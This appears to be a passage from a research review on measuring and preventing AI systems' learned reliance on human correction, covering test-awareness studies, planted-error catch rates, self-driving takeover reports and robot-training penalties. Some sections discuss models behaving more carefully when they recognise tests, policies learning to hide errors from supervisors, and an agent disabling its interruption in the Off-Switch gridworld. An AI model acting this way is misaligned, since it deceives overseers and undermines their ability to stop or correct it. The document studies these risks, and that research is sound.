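*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure of how well they ranked test transcripts above real ones, where 0.5 is chance. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The answers also depended on the question. GPT-5.4 almost never classed tasks from a small version of SWE-bench as tests when asked about their motivation, but usually did when asked about their origin.

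These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, assuming it answers honestly. They don't show that it thinks about being tested while it works, or that such thoughts change its behaviour. Evidence on whether they do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

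If two copies of an assistant both take special care during tests, the tests could hide a real difference in how careless they are in everyday use. Random assignment doesn't help, because both copies recognise the test. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, suggests a check. It added a sentence telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and this greatly reduced the bias. The paper argues that the sentence would have had no effect if the models had already been treating the prompt as a test. If such a sentence reduces an assistant's errors, the assistant was not taking full care in the original test. If the errors stay the same, the assistant may have recognised the test all along, or it may be no more careful when it knows it is being tested.

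*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting tests to resemble ordinary use and varying their format. A company can do better still by taking snapshots of real work and grading them afterwards, because the model then has no test to recognise.

### Planting known errors

Researchers measure the catch rate by planting known errors in work that people are about to review and counting how many the reviewers report. The researchers also include work without planted errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

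*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) used this method to test automatic checks on scientific code. The researchers made 65 changes with a planted defect, such as confusing degrees with radians, and 69 without one. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but most defects got through when the researchers left out the AI reviewer. The models that found the most defects also rejected the most clean changes. Most of their objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so a "clean" change may still contain errors.

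A reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. The researchers had a language model compare the reviewer's stated reasons with the planted errors, and the two matched in 44 of 46 rejections. But 11 of the planted errors came from objections the reviewer had raised in earlier work, so the test may have favoured errors the reviewer was good at finding.

Researchers can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors nobody found. If people catch 80% of planted errors and 40 real ones, the work probably contained about 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, so about 10 were missed. But if the planted errors were easier to spot and people caught only half of the real ones, the work contained 80. People may also check more carefully if they know that errors have been planted, which is why Anthropic didn't tell its testers about the dangerous commands. Researchers must remove planted errors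 before anyone uses the work, and keep them out of the training data.

### Measuring people's time and effort

To tell offloading from harmless reliance, researchers also have to measure the burden on people. Software can record how long users spend editing an assistant's code and link later repairs to the change that made them necessary. Short questionnaires can measure burdens other than time, such as a driver's stress.

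Records of how long people spend repairing a system's mistakes are easy to misread. Ten minutes without a keystroke may mean that someone is thinking hard or taking a break. Repair time also falls when people stop looking for errors or give up on the tool, so researchers need to measure the share of errors people catch over the same period.

### How many runs are enough?

Errors are rare, so small studies can easily miss a difference. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent runs needed in each group, or arm, is

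n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are the same, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 2% from 3% takes 7.84 × 0.0487/0.0001, or about 3,800 runs per arm. The table also covers the case where researchers count only the errors that remain after people have caught 95% of them.

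| Intended-error rates | Runs per arm, counting intended errors | Runs per arm, counting delivered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 370 | 7,800 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 78,000 |

Counting errors before anyone corrects them therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 20.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review methods on eight cases, with three attempts at each. One method found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If all the attempts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. After Kwon allowed for the repeated cases, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% threshold. Similarly, 3,800 runs of one trained copy give a precise error rate for that copy but little evidence about how another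 training run would turn out.

### Takeovers per mile

Takeovers, also called disengagements, are the best-known public measure of how much self-driving cars need people. The number per mile is

errors per mile × catch rate + unnecessary takeovers per mile.

Suppose a car makes 2 errors per 1,000 miles. Its safety drivers catch 90% of them and also take over once unnecessarily, for a total of 2.8 takeovers, or one every 357 miles. A year later, the car makes 3 errors per 1,000 miles, but the drivers have relaxed. They catch half the errors and take over unnecessarily only 0.5 times. The company can now report 500 miles per takeover, although uncaught errors have risen from 0.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

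California has required annual takeover reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014. The latest cover more than 9 million miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a press release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports exclude Level 2 systems and cars in commercial service. The department warns that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Comparisons over time are difficult too. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, criticised the self-driving company Nuro because its takeover rate was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but harder routes or more cautious drivers could also raise the rate.

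California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules drop the old reports, which counted routine and precautionary takeovers and, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies testing with a driver must instead report each month the takeovers prompted by a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies can't leave out a failure just because a simulation predicted no crash. They must also report miles driven and instances of hard braking by the automated system on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. These duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect,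 which would be 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were approved.

The new reports should contain fewer irrelevant takeovers, but they could miss learned reliance. A car that habitually passes too close to pedestrians may have no malfunction in the ordinary sense, because its software is doing what it learned to do. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so whether companies report this behavior may depend on how they interpret that word. If the safety driver brakes in time, the hard-braking rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only braking by the automated system.

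A carmaker could learn more from its own fleet by randomly assigning two software versions to the same cars and routes without telling drivers which one they have. A difference in takeovers would then come from the software. Graders would still need to check each version's planned actions, in case one version's errors were harder for drivers to notice.

### Replaying real coding sessions

Giving two coding assistants the same user is harder, because each user message responds to what the assistant has just done. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns recorded sessions into simulated users that can respond to a different assistant. A language model extracts what the original user wanted, what would satisfy each request and what led the user to make it. After every turn, the simulator checks the new assistant's work against this list and writes the next message. For example, if the original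 user objected to a premature commit, the simulated user objects only when the new assistant also commits too early.

To test the simulator, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions that users had objected to and the other to avoid them. They scored each replay as

s × (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1),

where s is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, which was not clearly better than chance.

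The score combines success and burden, so an agent can score well despite poor work. If the real user sent five messages, an agent that meets 80% of the goals with five messages scores 80%, and so does one that meets 40% with two. A study of offloading should report success and burden separately.

The simulated users are also imperfect. In 52% of replays, they asked for work that the real user had never requested. Simulated users also read every command and its result, whereas real users may skim. Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted anything they didn't object to, so a bug that the original user missed can count as satisfactory work. So the method is better at measuring how much guidance an assistant needs than at finding errors that users miss, unless researchers add hidden tests.

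### A study of one coding assistant

An experiment could separate learned reliance from inability in one assistant by training copies of a single saved version in isolated software projects with simulated users. Hidden tests find the errors, and a random draw decides whether the simulated user notices each one and has another model repair it. Across four conditions, users notice either 50% or 95% of errors, and training either ignores the repairs or reduces the reward by the effort they would take a person. In every condition, missed errors lower the reward and careful work takes the assistant more effort.

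With the values in the worked example, only the copies that get 95% of their errors repaired without a penalty should learn to work quickly. The engineers record this prediction before they begin.

They train four copies in each condition, or 16 in total. Eight copies can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if two conditions had the same effect, the probability that every copy in one would do worse than every copy in the other, in either direction, would be 2/70, or 2.9%. With three copies per condition it would be 2/20, or 10%, so no result could reach the 5% level.

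Each copy then attempts the same 1,000 new tasks without corrections, which gives 4,000 runs per condition. The tasks come from many projects and look like ordinary requests. The engineers use hidden tests to grade the work at handover, as in the benchmark by Cuadron and Gupta. They count unfinished requests and unnecessary questions separately. Their analysis accounts for the shared tasks and differences between training runs.

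To estimate inability, they repeat the tasks with a generous computing budget, several attempts and an instruction to search for errors. The results might look like this for the copies whose users noticed 95% of errors:

| Training | Errors in ordinary work | Errors with maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs ignored | 6% | 3% |
| Repairs penalised | 4% | 3% |

The 2-point difference in ordinary work would be learned reliance. The 3% error rate that remains with maximum effort would be mostly inability, and the other point would be carelessness that both kinds of copy share, perhaps because the reward penalises effort. If all four error rates were 6%, inability would be the best explanation. If the copies trained without a penalty still had a 5% error rate with maximum effort, they would have learned less skill as well as less care. That would also be learned reliance, since the way training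 treated corrections would have caused it.

Maximum effort may not bring out everything a model can do, so this method can overestimate inability. Simulated users who miss errors at random are also unrealistic, because real users tend to miss subtle errors.

The last stage therefore involves real users who have agreed to take part and don't work on safety-critical software. The company randomly gives each user a copy of the system trained with or without the penalty. It saves the code at handover, plants occasional errors to measure how often users catch them, and tracks repairs for three months. The analysis compares users instead of individual tasks, because one person's tasks are not independent of each other.

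If the 2-point difference persists, the copies trained without a penalty make 20 more errors per 1,000 tasks. Suppose users catch 16 of these and spend half an hour fixing each, while the other four are found later and take five hours each. The extra repairs take 28 hours. Because these copies are quicker, they also save users waiting time. If they save one minute per task, users save about 17 hours, so the assistant is offloading unless the computing it saves is worth more than the remaining 11 hours of repairs. If they save two minutes per task, users save about 33 hours, which is more than the repairs take, so the assistant has learned to rely on users without offloading.

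## How can training and design prevent offloading?

In the worked example, quick work scored higher than careful work because the recorded reward left out the effort people spent on repairs. Engineers can subtract a penalty for that effort from the reward. They can also keep a policy's mistakes out of the records it learns from, or make its mistakes easier for people to find. Researchers have tested the first two remedies on robots and simulated cars, but there is much less evidence for coding agents.

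### Putting a price on help

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, write the goal of training a supervised robot as maximising the average of

Σₜ (γᵗrₜ − λyₜ),

where rₜ is the task reward at step t, yₜ is 1 if a person intervenes at that step and 0 if not, and λ is the price of the help. With λ = 0.01, a rescue lasting 40 steps would cancel 0.4 of a success worth 1.

Their training rules don't use λ. Their method reduces human work by giving most of it to software. A second model estimates whether the robot is still making progress. When the estimate stalls, the software takes over and steers the robot towards a promising situation that it reached after an earlier intervention. On five tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, an earlier system for training robot arms. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with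 100 test attempts per method, the difference could be due to chance.

People had less to do because software did more of the rescuing, which doesn't show that the robot needed fewer rescues. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for using the software's help. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy and two automatic helpers, and it loses reward each time it calls a helper. It also regularly withholds the automatic help to test the policy alone, and lengthens these tests after the policy passes repeatedly. Like gradually removing a shield, this exposes the policy to its own mistakes. The human share of control fell to 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL on the same tasks. The policy's own reward still includes no penalty for help.

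### A car that drove off the road without a price

The clearest evidence that penalizing human takeovers can matter comes from a driving simulator. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a car with a person who could take the wheel at any time. Their method, HACO, gives no reward for reaching the destination. One value function learns to rate the person's actions above the actions they replaced, and passes these ratings back to earlier steps. Another estimates future penalties for takeovers. The policy is trained to choose actions that score high on the first and low on the second.

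The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover, and equals

C = 1 − (a · h) / (|a| |h|),

where a is the car's intended action and h is the person's, each written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the car accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, C is 2. If both brake, C is 0. The formula compares only the direction of the two actions, so a car that brakes gently when the person brakes hard pays nothing.

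The researchers then tested the trained cars on unfamiliar roads with nobody to take over.

| Training | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83% |
| Fewer but longer takeovers | 39.7% |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 0% |
| No cost for takeovers | 0% |

Without the penalty for needing help, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. Li, Peng and Zhou explain that forcing the person to take over raised the car's estimated value, because the person's actions had high ratings. This closely fits the definition of learned reliance, since the two versions differed only in that penalty. But the design made the problem unusually severe, because it favoured human actions and gave no reward for finishing the route to offset that. The researchers also trained each of the three altered versions only once.

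The car trained with a fixed penalty for each human takeover never left its starting point. People react late, so they may take over when the car is already correcting itself. A fixed penalty then punishes the right action as heavily as a mistake. HACO instead uses a small penalty when the car and the person agree.

With the full method, people controlled the car for about 8,300 of 30,000 training steps, and their share fell as the car learned. The car had about 30 safety violations during training, compared with about 2,800 for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that reached similar success over far more steps. But the car also became overcautious, driving slowly and often giving way at junctions, because supervisors had usually rescued it by slowing down.

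### Penalising the step before an intervention

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only a supervisor's decision to intervene, because a supervisor may know that something is wrong without knowing the best response. The algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action, then applies off-policy reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach emergency braking, whereas the penalty can lower the value of the earlier choices that made braking necessary. With a discount factor of 0.98, a choice that leads to the penalised action 20 steps later gets a value of about −0.67.

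In a simulated walking task where a good walker scores 100, the supervisor's own walking scored about 20. The policy trained with RLIF scored 103, while HG-DAgger, which imitates corrections, scored 12. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg in every test attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts. In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a pen, interventions became less frequent during training.

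RLIF depends on people intervening at sensible moments. In the pen task, it averaged 78 when the simulated supervisor intervened after poor actions and 35 when the supervisor intervened at random. A policy also earns the maximum reward of 0 if nobody ever intervenes, so a robot that does nothing would score perfectly unless its supervisor intervenes when it stalls.

Proxy value propagation (PVP) uses both the timing of a takeover and the person's action. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the person's action a high value and the action it replaced a low one, then spread these values to steps without human input. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied the idea to a delivery robot and a robot dog. At each takeover step, training minimises

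(Q(s, h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a) + 1)²,

which pulls the value of the person's action h towards 1 and that of the robot's action a towards −1. The policy also imitates the person directly.

Each robot trained for 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the robot avoided a walking person in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for a policy that imitated a similar amount of human driving. The robot dog followed a person around a sharp turn in all 20 trials, while the imitation policy always failed. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty for overridden actions, because the imitation policy didn't learn from corrections. Peng, Liu and Zhou report that their method needed less expert intervention than PVP or HACO in a simulator, but they give no takeover counts for the real robots.

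### How often is the person right?

All these methods treat an intervention as evidence about the robot's behaviour. The human study in *Q-OIL*, from November 2026, found that evidence to be noisy. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value function to compare each correction with the action it replaced. The person's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If the figure is 60%, 40 of every 100 fixed penalties for interventions fall on actions that were at least as good as the person's.

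By the same value function, 30.1% of whole interventions also left the robot further from its goal. This measure may be too harsh, because a person may choose a different grasp from the reference policy's or back away to try again.

People mostly intervened when progress had stalled for several steps, and the robot's last action was often no worse than usual, so it is hard to know which action to penalize. But intervening after stalls offers some protection against excessive caution, since a robot that stands still to avoid interventions would soon cause one.

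*Q-OIL* rewards the corrected steps instead of penalizing them, and uses a separate value function so that the bonus doesn't also reward earlier mistakes. When a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, people took over 17 times, compared with 36 times under similar training without the bonus. The robot then completed the task in 50% of attempts, compared with none without the bonus. Each method was trained only once, but the result shows that rewarding corrections doesn't have to increase the need for them.

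Another response to inconsistent supervisors is to plan for bad outcomes. *GAINS* (2026) estimates the range of returns each action could bring and chooses according to the worst part of that range. On two real robot tasks, the trained robots finished faster than the people who had demonstrated the tasks, so such caution doesn't necessarily make a robot slow.

### Keeping mistakes out of the records

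Imitation learning has no reward from which to subtract a cost, so engineers have to change the data. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, did this with a system called Sirius. It sorts recorded steps into human demonstrations, human corrections, ordinary robot actions and the 15 robot actions before each correction. Those 15 actions cover about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. Each step in a category has the weight

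w = desired share of training / share of the data.

The weighting makes corrections half of training, keeps demonstrations at their original share and excludes the robot's actions just before corrections. If the data contain 10% demonstrations, 5% corrections, 5% actions just before corrections and 80% ordinary robot actions, a correction gets a weight of 10, an ordinary robot action 0.5 and an action just before a correction 0.

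Over three rounds of work and retraining on four tasks, the robots succeeded more often without help, and the share of human control fell. Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In simulation, success dropped when the researchers treated the 15 actions like any others, which is direct evidence that removing them helps. But only one operator supervised each task and had to watch the robot constantly, so the share of human control is an incomplete measure of the operator's burden.

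A fixed two-second window misses older mistakes, such as the badly angled grasp that caused trouble much later at the espresso machine. It also keeps the policy from copying the last mistake but doesn't show it what to do instead. Ren and colleagues moved drivers' corrections earlier, which supplies a better action for that moment.

In value learning, Liu and colleagues look for the start of the trouble. They train a network on demonstrations to estimate progress, and treat a drop before a takeover as the beginning of the poor stretch. From the training targets in that stretch they subtract up to

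max(Q(s, a) − Q(s, h), 0),

where a is the robot's action at the takeover and h is the person's. The subtraction is largest near the end of the stretch, where the link to the takeover is clearest. If the value function rates the robot's action at 0.6 and the person's at 0.5, the last target falls by 0.1. If it already ranks the person's action higher, nothing changes, even if both values are too high. This is the method that outperformed HIL-SERL in their robot tests.

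*ReF-HIL*, from September 2026, instead trains the value function to score the robot's last few actions before an intervention lower than the human reference action, by at least the penalty for one step. Luo and colleagues report unaided success rates of 91.7% to 100% on five tasks, while HIL-SERL reached at most 16.7% with the same demonstrations and schedule. When they removed the guidance for the value function, success at routing two cables fell from 95% to 46.7%. That test removed both the human reference and the lower scores for earlier actions, so it doesn't show how much the lower scores contributed.

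*ReF-HIL* also keeps the policy's actions close to those people have used. This restriction helped on four tasks, but removing it on a gear-fitting task raised success from 95% to 100% and cut the time per attempt by about half.

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its value function learns from the total reward that followed each recorded action, including any success a person secured, so it can credit a mistake for the rescue that followed. Even so, the robot took no more than 30 minutes to reach 99% success at inserting a USB plug, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours. On this one short task, at least, the benefit of learning quickly from corrections outweighed any harm from misplaced credit.

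### What happens if the price is wrong?

In the worked example, each catch places a burden of 30 on people. If engineers set the penalty at only 15, quick work scores 9.50 − 0.095 × 15 = 8.08 and careful work scores 7.81, so the policy still works quickly. The same thing happens if they apply the full penalty rate but record only half the repair time.

A penalty that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose the policy can also ask the user to settle every doubtful choice. This prevents all errors and earns the policy 7.50 after subtracting effort and delay, but it takes time worth 1 to the user, which nobody records.

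| Charge per catch | Quick work | Careful work | Asking every time | Policy learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.50 | work quickly |
| 30 | 6.65 | 7.67 | 7.50 | work carefully |
| 60 | 3.80 | 7.38 | 7.50 | ask every time |

When everything is counted, asking is worth only 6.50, so the highest penalty on repairs shifts people's work from making repairs to answering questions. Composer asked needless questions for a similar reason, since risky edits carried a penalty but questions didn't. Engineers therefore have to penalize questions and unfinished work as well as repairs. They also have to update the penalties, because an hour of an expert reviewer's time costs more than an hour of a casual user's.

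### Remedies for coding agents

A coding agent's reward could depend on what happens to its code over the following months, including bug fixes and the time they take. This would count faults that users had accepted, but waiting months conflicts with fast training cycles like Cursor's. One compromise is to train a second model on old projects to predict how much repair a change will need, and to reduce the agent's reward immediately based on that prediction. The agent might then learn to write faults that the second model misses. Later repairs can also result from a new requirement or someone else's change. None of the coding studies covered so far trained an agent on the repairs its code later needed.

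There is better evidence for an independent check before handover. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, agents completed more chains when told that verification had failed, but they were poor at checking one another's code. As Wang and colleagues argue, tests written by the same AI system as the code aren't independent evidence. Tests that people write once from the requirements can spare them repeated checking. Training should also penalize the agent for failing the check. Otherwise, it could learn to rely on the checker, as a robot might rely on an automatic helper. In a team of agents, a designated safety lead like the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' study can also help.

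Engineers can also reward an agent for pointing out the parts of its work it is unsure about. Suppose an unmarked error costs a user 30, an error the agent has marked costs 10, and checking a marked part that turns out to be fine costs 2. If p is the chance of an error, marking is worthwhile when

10p + 2(1 − p) < 30p,

which means when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The charge for unnecessary warnings keeps the agent from marking everything. Kalai and colleagues proposed a similar rule for answering questions, but none of the coding experiments described above trained an agent with one. It could help only if the agent's estimate of p is better than chance.

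Interfaces can make checking easier. Wang and colleagues note that agents' changes on a standard coding test are consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to review. They define verifiability as how often people's judgements of the work agree with its true quality. Their position paper recommends visual previews and summaries but doesn't test them. An experiment could test the previews by planting errors in some of the changes, randomly giving reviewers either the code alone or the code with a preview, and measuring their accuracy and time.

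Better interfaces help people catch more errors, but this can also weaken the policy's incentive to avoid them, as better supervision did in the worked example. A company that makes checking easier therefore still needs to penalize the policy for the repairs people make.

### When a price on correction makes a system avoid correction

People need to be able to stop an AI system, including when they are wrong about the danger or simply want it to stop. A charge for every intervention gives the policy a reason to prevent interventions. With error rate e, catch rate q and charge c, the expected charge per task is

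e × q × c.

With an error rate of 0.10, a catch rate of 0.95 and a charge of 30 for each caught error, quick work loses an average of 0.10 × 0.95 × 30 = 2.85. The AI can reduce this to 1.425 by halving its error rate, or by making errors harder to notice so that the catch rate halves. If the company also records missed errors and subtracts 100 for each, hiding an error replaces a charge of 30 with a loss of 100, so the AI no longer gains from hiding errors unless the missed ones are counted as successes.

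Recording missed errors doesn't help when a person stops the system for reasons unrelated to errors. In the Off-Switch gridworld, A2C learned to disable the interruption only because being stopped kept it from getting the reward at the goal. A penalty for being stopped would strengthen that incentive. In the robot and driving experiments, the person's command replaced the policy's, so the policy couldn't block it. Those experiments can't show whether a more capable system trained with such a penalty would resist being stopped.

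Algorithms that ignore human overrides remove the policy's incentive to resist them, but they also remove any incentive to need fewer of them. Giving the policy the reward it could have expected to earn each time it is stopped has the same weakness, because a careless action would receive full reward whenever someone stopped it.

Penalizing the error instead of the intervention avoids this conflict. Graders judge the policy's intended action whether or not a person stepped in. In the worked example, with a penalty of 28.5 for every error, caught or missed, quick work scores 6.65 and careful work scores 7.665, the same as with the full cost of repairs. The policy can't avoid the penalty by hiding an error from the supervisor, and a person can stop the system for other reasons without adding to it. Engineers could combine this penalty with a reward that makes up for lost time after a stop,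 so that the policy has a reason to avoid errors but not to avoid being stopped.

Grading every action would be expensive. If graders check a random 5% of tasks, a penalty of 570 for each error they find has the same average effect as a penalty of 28.5 per error when every task is graded, though the reward becomes noisier and training may need more data. The graders must also find errors that supervisors miss, or the policy will learn to make errors that neither group catches.

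HACO is a partial solution, since it gives only a small penalty for a takeover when the car was already doing what the person wanted. But it gives no penalty for a mistake that nobody interrupts, so training can still reward avoiding the supervisor's attention. A company could also leave interventions out of the reward and use them only to choose between finished versions. The policy would then have fewer chances to learn evasion, but the company would still favour versions whose errors people overlook, unless it also measured how often people catch errors.

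### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Side effect or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charge according to the size of the disagreement (HACO) | 83% of routes completed, 0% without the charge | Slow driving, and no charge for unnoticed mistakes |
| Penalise the step before an intervention (RLIF) | 100% and 95% success on two robot tasks | Poor results when interventions are badly timed |
| Rate human actions high and overridden ones low (PVP) | Mobile robots trained in 15 minutes beat imitation | Can teach poor corrections |
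| Let software do the rescuing (UniIntervene) | Human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% | The policy may rely on the software |
| Leave out the actions before a correction (Sirius) | Higher success and less human control over three rounds | Misses older mistakes |
| Lower the value of actions before an intervention (*ReF-HIL*) | 91.7% to 100% success on five robot tasks | Keeping close to human actions slowed one task |
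| Reward only the corrected steps (*Q-OIL*) | 17 takeovers instead of 36 on one task | Reinforces mistakes if the bonus spreads |
| Charge a coding agent for later repairs | No training experiment | Slow feedback and uncertain blame |
| Check code independently before handover | Completed chains rose from 51% to 59% | Repairs can break working features |
| Reward warnings about doubtful code | No training experiment with coding agents | Too many warnings if they are free |
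| Make code easier to check | Proposed but not tested | More catches can weaken the incentive for care |
| Charge for graded errors and not for stops | No direct test | Needs graders who find what supervisors miss |
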